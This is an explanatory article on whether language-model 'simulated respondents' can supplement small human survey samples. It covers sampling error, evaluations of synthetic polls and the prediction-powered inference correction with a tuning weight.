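# Simulated survey respondents as a supplement to human samples

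## Survey estimates, sampling error and simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model's answer to a survey question, given as if by a person with a stated profile. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. It can, for example, give an opinion on farm subsidies in the voice of a 62-year-old Ohio farmer. Some researchers call these answers synthetic or silicon respondents. Because they cost almost nothing and interviews with people are expensive, pollsters and social scientists have begun to ask whether simulated answers can make the estimates from a small human sample more accurate. To judge that, one first needs to know how far off those estimates are likely to be on their own.

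### Sampling error

Most survey results are estimates of the share of a population, such as all adults in a country, who would choose a given answer if everyone were asked. A survey asks only a sample of them. In a simple random sample, every member of the population has the same chance of being selected, and the share of the sample who say yes is the estimate of the share of the population who would say yes. The two shares rarely match exactly, because chance determines who is selected. Statisticians call this difference sampling error.

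Suppose that 60% of a population would say yes to a question and 40% would say no. If a yes is scored as 1 and a no as 0, the variance of one person's answer, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging the answers of n people divides that variance by n, which gives 0.0024 for 100 people. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the miss, which is 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 60/40 case to make the standard point that quadrupling the sample halves the error. A sample of 400 people therefore has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and halving it again takes 1,600. Because extra precision quickly becomes expensive, even a small gain from a cheap source is worth having.

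Newspapers usually print the margin of error instead of the standard error. At the customary 95% level, the margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Pew Research Center's guide *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls* explains that if a pollster fielded the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true value. For 100 people and a 60/40 question, the margin is 9.6 points, so a result between 50% and 70% would be unremarkable. A margin of 3 points requires 1,067 people, and it applies only to the whole sample. Hispanic adults make up about 15% of American adults, so a sample of that size would include about 160 of them, and the margin for that group would be 8 points.

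### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Sampling error has no preferred direction. Over many repeated samples the misses on one side cancel those on the other, and the average comes out right. Bias is the part that does not cancel: the distance between the truth and the average of the estimates that a method would give if one repeated it many times. The variance of an estimate is its scatter around that average. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, takes in both:

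mean squared error = bias² + variance

If a simulator (a language model together with its prompt or fine-tuning) always puts the yes share at 66% on the earlier 60/40 question, its estimate has no variance and a bias of 6 points, so its mean squared error is 36 squared points. A random sample has no bias, so its mean squared error equals its variance, which is 24 squared points for 100 people and 48 for 50. On this question, the simulator is more accurate than a sample of 50 people but less accurate than a sample of 100. Bang and colleagues average such comparisons over many questions to express a simulator's value as an equivalent number of human respondents.

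Simulating more respondents reduces sampling error but not the simulator's own error. Ten thousand respondents from the same simulator would still give a yes share of 66%. The textbook formula would give a margin of error of less than 1 point, although the true share would be 6 points away. A margin computed from the number of simulated respondents measures how much the simulator's estimate would vary between runs, not how far it is from the public's answer.

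An estimate with a small bias and a small variance can still have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased estimate with a large variance, and an estimate from only 50 interviews has a large variance. Any case for letting a fallible model influence a poll depends on the reduction in variance outweighing the added bias.

### Design effects, nonresponse and coverage

Few real surveys are simple random samples. Pew runs a probability panel, a standing group of survey-takers recruited at random from the population. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 5,166 panelists answered the wave of late August 2026, and the margin of error was 1.6 points. A simple random sample of that size would have had a margin of about 1.4 points. The difference comes from the survey's design. Pew deliberately oversampled Asian adults relative to their share of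 the population, then weighted all respondents to match the country on traits such as age, education, party and 2024 vote. Weighting makes some people count more than others, and an estimate that depends heavily on a few people varies more from sample to sample.

The design effect, d, expresses this as the ratio of the estimate's variance to the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have had. A complex survey of n people is as precise as a simple random sample of n/d people, and n/d is called its effective sample size. Pew's rounded margins of error imply a d of roughly 1.4, which makes the 5,166 panelists equivalent to a simple random sample of about 3,750. The 252 panelists born in 2001 or later, with a margin of 7.5 points, are equivalent to about 170. Effective sample size is also the natural scale for judging simulated answers, since a method that uses them well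 should raise it without more interviews.

The margin of error does not account for errors caused by people missing from the survey. Coverage error arises when part of the population has no chance of selection. Pew, for example, draws its panel from a postal address list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Nonresponse error arises when selected people do not answer and would have answered differently from those who did. *Non-Response and Weighting* distinguishes unit nonresponse, when someone refuses the whole survey, from item nonresponse, when someone skips a question. In Pew's August wave, 92% of the sampled panelists responded, but many people had already been lost during and after recruitment. The response rate to the recruitment surveys was 12%, 74% of the respondents invited to join the panel agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active when the wave began.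 Multiplying all four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

A low response rate biases an estimate only when the people who don't respond differ on the question being measured and the weights fail to capture the difference. For example, supporters of a trailing candidate may lose interest in answering polls (Gigafact, 2020). Elections show how large such errors are in total, because polls can be compared with the actual result. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites an analysis of 4,221 late-campaign polls whose historical margin of error was 6 to 7 points, compared with the 3 points that pollsters usually report. Since independent errors add as squares, if sampling accounts for 3 points, all other sources together account for more than 5. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric"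 in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020).

This limits what simulated answers can do for a survey. If a method checks a simulator against a human sample that misses some kinds of people, the resulting estimate will tend to miss them too. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, therefore aim for more precision about the same target and do not claim to make an unrepresentative sample representative.

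### Why the question arose

Random selection is slow. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Kennedy describes mailing letters to home addresses and interviewing people by telephone if they are reluctant to answer online. Pew also pays each respondent, and in the August wave it paid between $5 and $20. Polling has become far more expensive because fewer people respond to surveys than used to, according to the University of Michigan Alumni Association's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026). Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, adds that rising costs have made high-quality polls scarcer relative to cheap ones, leaving some American states and localities without reliable data.

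The cheap polls mostly use opt-in panels, whose members signed themselves up. For a simple question about all adults, these panels may give results close to those of a probability panel. But they also attract people who click through for the reward and, lately, bots. Kennedy calculates that five bots each taking 200 one-dollar surveys a day could earn about $30,000 a month, whereas a member of Pew's panel could make about $22. If a model is corrected with "human" answers from an opt-in panel, some of those answers may also have come from a model.

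The idea of simulating respondents outright dates from 2023, when Argyle, Busby and colleagues published *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model, short first-person backstories drawn from real participants in American surveys, had it complete the same tasks as those participants, and compared the two sets of answers. They called the method silicon sampling. Pollsters had long used statistical models to extrapolate from the people they reached to those they did not, and in *Opportunities and risks of LLMs in survey research*, Rothschild, Brand and colleagues (2024) saw language models as an extension of that practice. They recommended simulated answers mainly for pilot tests of a questionnaire.

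### How a simulated respondent is made

The researcher starts with a profile, which may be invented or come from a census record or a past survey participant. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) used profiles with six attributes: race, sex, age, education, income and party. The prompt describes a person with those attributes, then gives the survey question and its answer options, and the model returns one of the options. The researcher repeats this for 100 profiles, or 10,000, and counts the answers as if they had come from a poll.

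*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes one of many variations, the "digital twin", in which the model receives detailed information about one real person instead of a handful of attributes, so that it can imitate that person. Some researchers start the model afresh for each small set of answers, while others request a large set of respondents in a single prompt. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) calls the first method slow silicon sampling and the second, which is much cheaper, fast silicon sampling.

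A more consequential choice is whether to simulate individual respondents or to describe a whole population and request the percentage choosing each option. Bang and colleagues requested percentages from most of their sixteen models. Three small models were poor at stating percentages, so the researchers used prompts that addressed these models as members of the population, then recorded the probability that each model assigned to each answer letter.

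A thousand individual answers from a model often do not add up to the shares that the model states when asked directly. Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same profile fifty times, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and for 57% of the profile-question pairs all fifty answers were identical. Real people who share a profile's six attributes disagree with one another. If every profile in a population leans 60/40 towards yes, and the model always returns the more likely answer, the simulated poll will show 100% yes. On 100 Pew questions, the distance between the counted answers and the human results was 0.46, meaning that 46% of the answers would have had to move to another option to match. Asking the model once for the percentages cut this distance to 0.22. For studies that need separate respondents, shuffling the order of the options and rewording the question between calls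 reduced the error by 21%.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the gap may be narrower in its successors. Bang and colleagues tested three newer models, comparing an average across sixteen personas per question with a direct request for the percentages. Averaging the personas was slightly better with one small model, slightly worse with Claude Fable 5.2, and clearly worse with GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither study found a consistent gain from using personas.

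A different advantage of individual predictions is that a researcher can compare each one with the answer the same person gave, and so measure the model's error for each person. Wei and Zhu point out that predictions that are too high or too low on average can still be useful if they tend to be higher for people whose true answers are higher, because the researcher can use the human sample to estimate the average error and subtract it. A predicted share cannot be corrected this way because it is only one set of percentages for one question. If it is 6 points too high, some of that error will remain in any average that includes it.

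### Three ways to use the answers

Replacement uses simulated answers with no human answers to the target question. The resulting estimate is only as accurate as the simulator, and Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports poor results. The boundary of this category is not sharp. Rothschild and colleagues ask whether a model's answers are still "synthetic" if its developers have fine-tuned it on millions of real survey responses. For someone judging an estimate, the practical test is whether any people answered the target question, because nobody can measure the estimate's error without their answers.

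Augmentation keeps the human sample and adds simulated answers to it. The person-level form also needs an auxiliary file, a large dataset such as census microdata that contains people's characteristics but not their answers to the target question. The simulator predicts an answer for everyone in the file and the human sample. Researchers then use the prediction errors in the human sample to correct the average prediction for the file. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

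Pooling requires less data, since it needs neither profiles nor an auxiliary file. The researcher averages the simulator's predicted shares with the poll's result, as though the model had contributed a certain number of extra respondents. That number is hard to choose because a small poll is too noisy to show how large the simulator's error is on the question at hand. The researcher therefore has to base the weight on the simulator's record on similar questions to which the human answers are already known.

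## Testing whether simulated answers can stand alone

A large simulated poll can mislead more than a small one because extra simulated respondents do not reduce the simulator's own error. Suppose the public splits evenly on a question, but 55% of a simulator's respondents say yes. The simulator is about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people, which has a standard error of 5 points. A researcher who collects 10,000 answers from it will still calculate a margin of error of 1 point and conclude that between 54% and 56% of the public would say yes.

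The table shows how the interval narrows around the wrong number as answers accumulate, if each simulated answer is an independent draw with a 55% chance of being a yes. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Simulated answers | Textbook margin of error | Typical error | Chance that the interval contains the true 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 7.1 points | 83% |
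| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 5.2 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 5.0 points | practically zero |

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) raised the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, and the average error across their questions fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had come from sampling, ten times as many respondents would have cut it to about 2.2 points.

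### Familiar questions and new ones

Morris and colleagues wrote for Verasight, a survey firm that sells interviews with its own human panel and therefore benefits if simulated respondents fail. But their reports describe the designs in enough detail for readers to judge them, and in their fourth experiment they tried to build the best simulator they could.

In the first test, the researchers listed the demographic traits and party of each of 1,500 real panelists in a paragraph, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predict that person's answers to three questions. The predicted share approving of President Trump was about 4 points off, which is not much worse than a second human poll might do. The individual predictions were less reassuring, since the model labeled about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving. It also put the wrong side in the lead on a question that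 pollsters seldom ask, whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes can be built. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of model. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes Verasight's results for several models on Trump approval and on which party people would vote for in the midterms, with errors ranging from 4 to 23 points. Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", while about 3% of the people did.

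Giving the model more information about each person did not reliably improve its predictions. In the second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5 each person's voting frequency and opinion of Trump's tariffs, and had it reason before answering. Predictions of the midterm vote improved, but predictions of Trump's approval got worse, and answers on immigration remained very inaccurate. The third experiment used GPT-5.2 and 52 questions on health care, education, technology and other subjects, with a total of 305 answer options. The average error was 14.5 points per option, which is very poor for questions with about six options each. If people split 40, 25, 15, 10, 6 and 4 percent over six options, predicting an equal share for every option would be off by only 10.6 points on average.

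For the fourth experiment, THESEUS, Morris and colleagues drew 1,000 adult citizens from the 2023 American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. They added facts about each person's local area, such as its median income and its 2020 vote. The survey doesn't record political attitudes, so they used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news habits. They then gave GPT-5.4 each full profile and had it estimate how likely that person was to give each answer to 16 questions. They weighted the results to match the country and compared them with what the 15,000 panelists had said.

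A repeat of a human poll would not match those benchmarks exactly either. To estimate the gap, the researchers repeatedly drew 1,000 people at random from the human data and measured how far each small poll fell from the full result, calling the average distance the sampling floor. THESEUS came near this floor on midterm vote (an error of 1.8 points) and Trump approval (2.1 points). Its average error across all 16 questions was 6.6 points. The error was 8.8 points on DC statehood, 9.2 on deportation policy, 11.0 on the federal budget, and 12.8 on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which took place after the model was trained.

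We can convert each error into the size of the random sample that would miss by the same amount on average. A random sample's average miss is about 0.8 standard errors, so on an evenly split question, a miss of 2.1 points corresponds to a sample of roughly 360 people. A miss of 6.6 points corresponds to about 37 people, and one of 12.8 points to about 10. The conversion is rough because the questions were not all evenly split, but it shows how much one simulator's value can vary from question to question.

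Memory is one possible reason for the pattern. A language model trained on thousands of published results on presidential approval can come close by repeating them. Morris and colleagues point to a second reason, which is that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in answers about Trump and the midterms. An ordinary regression on those traits would then do well too. Neither reason fully explains the pattern, because DC statehood is also an old and partisan issue, and THESEUS missed it by almost 9 points.

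The researchers also estimated how much of the 6.6-point error came from each source. The predicted attitudes were off by about 3.6 points on average, and the researchers attributed the remaining 3.0 points to GPT-5.4. That subtraction probably understates the model's error. If the two errors were independent, their squares would roughly add up to the square of the total, and the model's part would be about 5.5 points. The most useful prompt change was having the model reason through each person's politics and background before answering, which lowered the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

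The researchers estimate that the 15,000 human interviews that supplied THESEUS's political attitudes would cost $65,000 to $70,000. That expense makes sense for someone who wants to ask the same simulated population many further questions, but only if the answers are good, and THESEUS did worst on new questions.

### The 2026 Senate races

When a model is tested on past elections, it is hard to tell skill from memory. Argyle, Busby and colleagues, for example, matched real participants' votes about 90% of the time, but their model's training data could have included information about some of those elections. Predicting something that has not happened yet is a cleaner test. Verasight did this for 14 competitive Senate races and published the results in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, two weeks after the vote.

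For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 profiles from a large table of population types that it had calibrated to the 2024 election result and Pew's current figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol, a leading OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each profile would vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and later compared them with polling averages from the same date.

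| | Simulated polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

An error on the margin is twice the error on a candidate's share, so the simulated polls typically missed each candidate's share by about 4 points. A perfectly random sample of about 145 voters in each state would have been as accurate. That is a respectable result for forecasts that needed no new interviews, but it is still worse than the real polls, which were unusually inaccurate that year. With only 14 races, some of the difference may be luck.

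Mean squared error is bias squared plus variance, so the average lean can be removed using the two rows on error. This leaves about 6.0 points of error for the simulated polls and 5.1 for the real ones. Most of the simulator's disadvantage therefore came from leaning in one direction across all the states, rather than from failing to tell states apart. An analyst who has human answers for comparison can measure a constant lean and remove it. Here the real polls leaned the same way, so using them would have removed only part of the simulator's lean.

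Elections are also an easy case for a simulator because voters split largely by party, past results are public down to the county, and newspapers write about the candidates for months. Few ordinary survey questions have that much public information about them.

### Spread within groups and gaps between them

A simulator can get the national result right while being wrong about every group in the country. For example, if a population has two equally large groups, and 70% of the first and 30% of the second say yes, the national share is 50%. A model that always gives the more likely answer for each profile will produce 100% for the first group and 0% for the second, which still averages to 50%. But the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 100, and all disagreement within them is gone. A model that gives every profile an even chance of saying yes also produces 50% nationally, but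 it erases the gap.

The Pew Research Center's test of digital twins found signs of the first distortion. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that the twins performed poorly overall and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to show some answers as nearly universal. In the example with two groups, both of these faults occur because the model replaces a tendency with a certainty.

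Verasight found the second distortion. In the THESEUS experiment, the errors were 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 nationally. The simulated Democrats were not Democratic enough and the simulated Republicans not Republican enough, so their errors partly cancelled out in the national figure. In the Senate test, the differences between demographic groups were mostly in the right direction but too small. The simulated figures had a correlation of 0.79 with those from a large survey of voters. The largest errors were among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

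The difference from Pew may come partly from how Verasight obtained the answers. A model can express uncertainty if it gives a probability for each profile, but not if it must choose one answer. The THESEUS profiles may also have contributed, because the researchers predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models. If each model made its predictions without using the others', some simulated Republicans would have had a Democratic voting record, and a language model given such a profile would plausibly answer near the middle. That would also explain why the researchers did not see the same flattening among Black voters or college graduates, since race and education came directly from the census records.

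The broadest study of groups suggests that users cannot know in advance which distortion to expect. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health and crime to technology and values. Depending on the topic, the models either compressed or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions, two models misrepresented the same group in different ways. The models tended to erase group differences in self-reported circumstances, such as access to services. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

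Ratto also tested whether the models could beat a forecast that gives every group the survey's overall average. This is a very easy test, but the models failed it. A model can fail even if it correctly predicts which way each group leans, because it may exaggerate how far. In the two-group example, the overall average of 50% is off by 20 points for each group, while the model that exaggerates is off by 30.

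Too little spread also damages any analysis of how answers relate to each other or to people's traits. The standard early demonstration is *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* by Bisbee and colleagues (2024). They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, by now a very old model, adopt the profiles of real participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and rate their feelings toward social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human ones but varied much less between simulated people. The researchers then estimated relationships such as how feelings toward a group change with a person's characteristics. According to *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion article in a campaign-industry magazine, 48% of these relationships differed significantly from the human ones, and nearly a third of those (about 15% of all the relationships) pointed in the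 opposite direction. The same prompt also gave different results when the researchers repeated it over three months.

Low spread in simulated answers adds to the false precision of a large simulated sample. On a rating scale, the margin of error depends on how much the answers vary. If simulated ratings have half the standard deviation of human ones, 1,000 of them will appear as precise as 4,000 human ratings, even if their average is wrong.

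Richer profiles have not solved the problem. The twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's own was 0.20. A correlation of that size accounts for 4% of the variation among people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person. The paper lists stereotyping and too little variation between individuals among the main distortions.

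### Where simulations have come close

The most impressive favourable result comes from Ashokkumar and colleagues, whose study appeared in Nature in 2026. They used a language model to predict the results of 70 survey experiments conducted with Americans. In such an experiment, different people receive different versions of a message, and the effect is the difference between their average answers. In the 2024 working paper, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.85. The correlation was no lower for experiments that were still unpublished, which the model could not have read about.

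This is consistent with the poor results on opinion polls. If a model overstates support for a policy by 6 points among people who read either message, the error disappears when one average is subtracted from the other. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it would still be 0.85 if every predicted effect were doubled. A simulator may be good at ranking effects, which is all a researcher needs when choosing which of ten messages to test on people, but a pollster has to publish the actual share of the public that supports something.

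*Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a similar study in market research, by the consultancy PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive. The study covered 57 American surveys in which about 9,300 people had rated how willing they were to buy proposed personal-care products. The simulated consumers reached roughly 90% of human survey reliability, a measure of how well a repeat of the same human survey would agree with the first. The study compared their answers with what people said they would buy rather than what they later bought, although the human surveys share this weakness.

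Other close matches are also on single levels of opinion. A 2025 study with Chilean survey data, which *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* also discusses, got excellent results on some questions about trust, but accuracy varied a good deal between other questions and between demographic groups. Combined with the THESEUS results on Trump approval, this suggests that simulators can sometimes replace a poll on a familiar question, although recent human answers to such questions usually already exist.

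The strongest claim for simulated polls comes from a British study of 7,755 participants, which compared a simulated audience made by the company Electric Twin with human samples from seven online services. CMOtech Asia reports that the simulated results fell within the range of the human samples on most questions. Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin and a visiting senior fellow at the London School of Economics, told Research Live that the approach could be trusted for exploratory research (*Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*).

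The human samples differed by as much as 20 points on voting intention, even though the researchers used the same recruitment targets and weighting for all of them. A simulator can fall within a range that wide and still be badly wrong. However, a single cheap online sample isn't a reliable measurement either, so a client who would otherwise buy one might do no worse with the simulation on a given question, though the client couldn't tell from either one which was closer to the truth.

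Commercial interests are common in this literature. Prolific, a company that recruits human participants for online studies, reached the opposite conclusion to Electric Twin's. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a survey of 996 Americans, which Prolific's researchers tried to reproduce with simulated respondents. Giving the model demographic profiles produced three times the error of asking it directly for the overall percentages. But sellers of human panels are not the only source of evidence against replacing human respondents. Jang and colleagues, who do not sell interviews, had earlier reported results that agree with Prolific's, and Ratto's findings on groups support the same conclusion as Verasight's.

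### How to check a simulator

Researchers considering a simulator can run a test of this kind on their own subject. The most important precaution is to choose questions whose human results did not exist when the model's training ended. Researchers should also turn off web search, since the model may otherwise look up a poll, and save the predictions before the human answers arrive. They should include some familiar questions too, but score them separately. If a simulator misses by 2 points on presidential approval and by 12 on recent events, the average error of 7 overstates the first error and understates the second. Researchers should record the exact model version and prompt, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

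Part of the gap between simulated and human results comes from sampling error in the human benchmark. Suppose that, over many questions, the simulator typically differs by 6 points from random samples of 400 people. On an even split, a sample of that size has a standard error of 2.5 points. Subtracting the squares, 36 − 6.25, leaves about 30, so the simulator's own typical error is about 5.5 points. This correction works only as an average over many questions, and nobody can tell how much of the gap on a single question comes from the simulator and how much from the sample.

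An error of 5.5 points is hard to judge without knowing how well a simpler method would have done. Useful baselines include the latest published result on the most similar question, a regression on party and demographics from an older survey, and a single request to the model for the overall percentages. For a state election, the baseline is the state's margin in the last presidential race. For groups, it is Ratto's forecast that everyone matches the national average. If a simulator with thousands of profiles cannot beat these baselines, the profiles add cost and a false impression of detail.

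The researcher should next compare the spread of simulated and human answers, looking at the share choosing each option, including "don't know" and the rarely chosen ones, and at how often people with the same profile disagree. For a rating scale, the researcher should compare standard deviations. Anyone who plans to use the data to study relationships between variables has to test those relationships too, because Bisbee and colleagues found them wrong in data whose averages looked fine.

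Finally, the researcher should calculate errors separately for each group that the survey will report on, using absolute values so that overestimates and underestimates for different groups don't cancel out. This requires a larger human sample than the national comparison does. A benchmark of 100 people from one group will differ from that group's true figure by about 4 points on average through chance alone, so a simulator's measured error on a single question is weak evidence of its accuracy for that group. Averaging the errors over twenty or thirty questions gives a usable figure. Agreement between several models can't replace these comparisons, because models can share the same mistakes.

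Passing the test supports using the simulator on similar questions about the same population, but it doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be accurate. In THESEUS, errors on one set of questions ranged from under 2 points to nearly 13. Researchers still need to ask some people any new question that matters, and they can use those answers for more than checking the simulator.

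## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Suppose a pollster asks 200 people a yes/no question and 46% say yes. A simulator predicts yes for 58% of the same people, so it overstates the yes share in this sample by 12 points. The pollster also has a very large auxiliary file, and the simulator predicts yes for 56% of the people in it. If it overstates the yes share by 12 points there too, the true share is 56 − 12 = 44%.

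Prediction-powered inference (PPI) consists of this calculation and a margin of error for the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and tried it on data from astronomy, ecology and protein science, where a model's predictions cost far less than measurements. Whether 44% is a better estimate than the plain human result of 46% depends on how much each would vary from one sample of 200 people to the next.

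### Why the simulator's bias cancels

Let Y be a person's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let f be the simulator's prediction for that person. The human sample has n people and the file has N. The corrected estimate is

mean of f in the file + mean of (Y − f) in the human sample

If the sample and the file are both random samples of the same population, then over many repetitions the first term averages to the population mean of f. The second averages to the population mean of Y minus that of f. The two means of f cancel, leaving the population mean of Y, which is the quantity the pollster wants to estimate.

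The argument works for any simulator, however bad. If a simulator predicted yes for everybody, the file would give 100%, the average error in the human sample would be −54 points, and the corrected estimate would be 46%, the same as without the simulator. A useless simulator therefore does not bias the result, but it can make it noisier. If the file and the human sample contain different people, the variance of the corrected estimate is

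Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

With census microdata on hundreds of thousands of people, the second part is close to zero. The first part depends on how much the prediction errors vary from person to person. If the errors vary less than the answers themselves, the correction makes the estimate more precise.

Let σ_Y and σ_f be the standard deviations of the answers and the predictions, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

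Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

This is smaller than σ_Y² only if σ_f² is smaller than 2ρσ_Yσ_f, so ρ must exceed σ_f/(2σ_Y), half the ratio of the two standard deviations. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition in terms of covariance.

If the simulator gives yes/no answers, they vary about as much as human ones, so the ratio is close to 1 and the correlation has to exceed about 0.5. Suppose the correlation in the example is 0.35. The 46% estimate from people alone has a standard error of 3.5 points, while the corrected estimate of 44% has one of 4.0. After adding thousands of simulated answers, the pollster has the precision of a sample of about 155 people instead of 200.

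A pollster who plans to use the correction should request probabilities from the simulator rather than yes-or-no answers. Predicted probabilities of saying yes have much less spread than ones and zeros. If they are accurate, in the sense that 30% of the people with a prediction of 30% do say yes, then the covariance of Y and f equals the variance of f and the condition always holds. The original PPI formula would then be as good as any weighted version of it. With a correlation of 0.35, such probabilities would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, compared with 50 for the answers.

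### The tuning weight

Few simulators are that accurate, so it is safer to give the predictions only as much influence as they deserve. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, do this with a tuning weight, λ:

mean of Y in the human sample + λ × (mean of f in the file − mean of f in the human sample)

A weight of 0 gives the plain human result, and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI estimate with its terms in a different order. The difference in brackets averages out to zero over repeated samples, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. With a very large file, the variance is

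(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²)/n

As λ rises from zero, this first falls and then rises again. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight, λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, and putting that weight back into the formula gives

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n

The best weight therefore multiplies the variance of the human result by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the answers. This factor doesn't depend on the average level or spread of the predictions. A simulator that is 12 points too high and exaggerates every difference between people is as useful as one with neither fault, provided that ρ is the same.

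In the example, the two standard deviations are almost equal, so the best weight is about 0.35. The sample's average prediction is 2 points above the file's, so the estimate moves down by 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 points.

| | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone (λ = 0) | 46% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Best weight (λ = 0.35) | 45.3% | 3.3 points | 228 |
| Full weight (λ = 1) | 44% | 4.0 points | about 155 |

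The last column is the effective sample size, which is n/(1 − ρ²) at the best weight. The simulator has added the equivalent of 28 interviews. The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so it is small for weak correlations and much larger for strong ones. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.2 adds the equivalent of 8 interviews, 0.5 adds 67 and 0.7 adds 192.

An approximate weight can still improve the estimate. The variance formula is symmetric around its minimum, so any weight between zero and twice the best one gives a lower variance than the human sample alone. In the example, that range extends to 0.70. A pollster who guessed 0.2 would still reduce the variance, but full weight is well outside the range and would increase it.

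Artificial data from the *PPI++* experiments show the same pattern. The answers had a standard deviation of 1, and each prediction was the true answer plus random noise. When the noise also had a standard deviation of 1, the correlation was 0.71. Despite this high correlation, full weight gained nothing over using the human data alone, because 0.71 is exactly half the ratio of the predictions' standard deviation to the answers'. A weight of 0.5 would halve the variance. When the noise had a standard deviation of 2, full weight would quadruple the variance, while a weight of 0.2 would still cut it by a fifth. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested real surveys with 100 human answers in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They found that full weight lowered the average effective sample size by 32% to 43%, depending on how they produced the simulated answers, and that a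 tuned weight raised it slightly.

The file needs to be large relative to the human sample, but not enormous. In general, the best weight is ρσ_Y/σ_f divided by (1 + n/N), and using it multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N). The 200 interviews in the example would be worth 225 with a file of 2,000 people, instead of 228, and 213 with a file of only 200. Simulating 100,000 people instead of 10,000 adds almost no precision.

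### The correction as a form of weighting

It may seem odd that predictions for people nobody interviewed can say anything about the 200 who were available. The reason is easiest to see by splitting the sample according to the simulator's prediction. A correlation of 0.35 implies that about 60.8% of the people with a predicted yes actually said yes, compared with 25.5% of those with a predicted no. People of the first kind make up 58% of the sample but only 56% of the file, so by chance the pollster has interviewed slightly too many of them. Reweighting the two kinds to the file's proportions gives

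0.56 × 60.8% + 0.44 × 25.5% = 45.3%

This is the same estimate as before, and the tuning weight is the 35.3-point gap between the two percentages. The simulator sorts people into two groups with different opinions, and the file gives the correct proportion of each. Pollsters do the same thing when they weight a sample by education or past vote.

Ordinary weighting therefore removes some of the same error as the correction. If a survey's weights already match the population on age, education and party, and the simulator uses only those three traits, the weighted sample and the file will have nearly the same average prediction. The difference in brackets will then be close to zero, and the simulator will correct little. It can still help if its predictions reflect combinations of traits that the weights leave out, such as young Republicans without a degree. The corrected estimate should be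 compared with the survey's usual weighted estimate rather than the unweighted mean.

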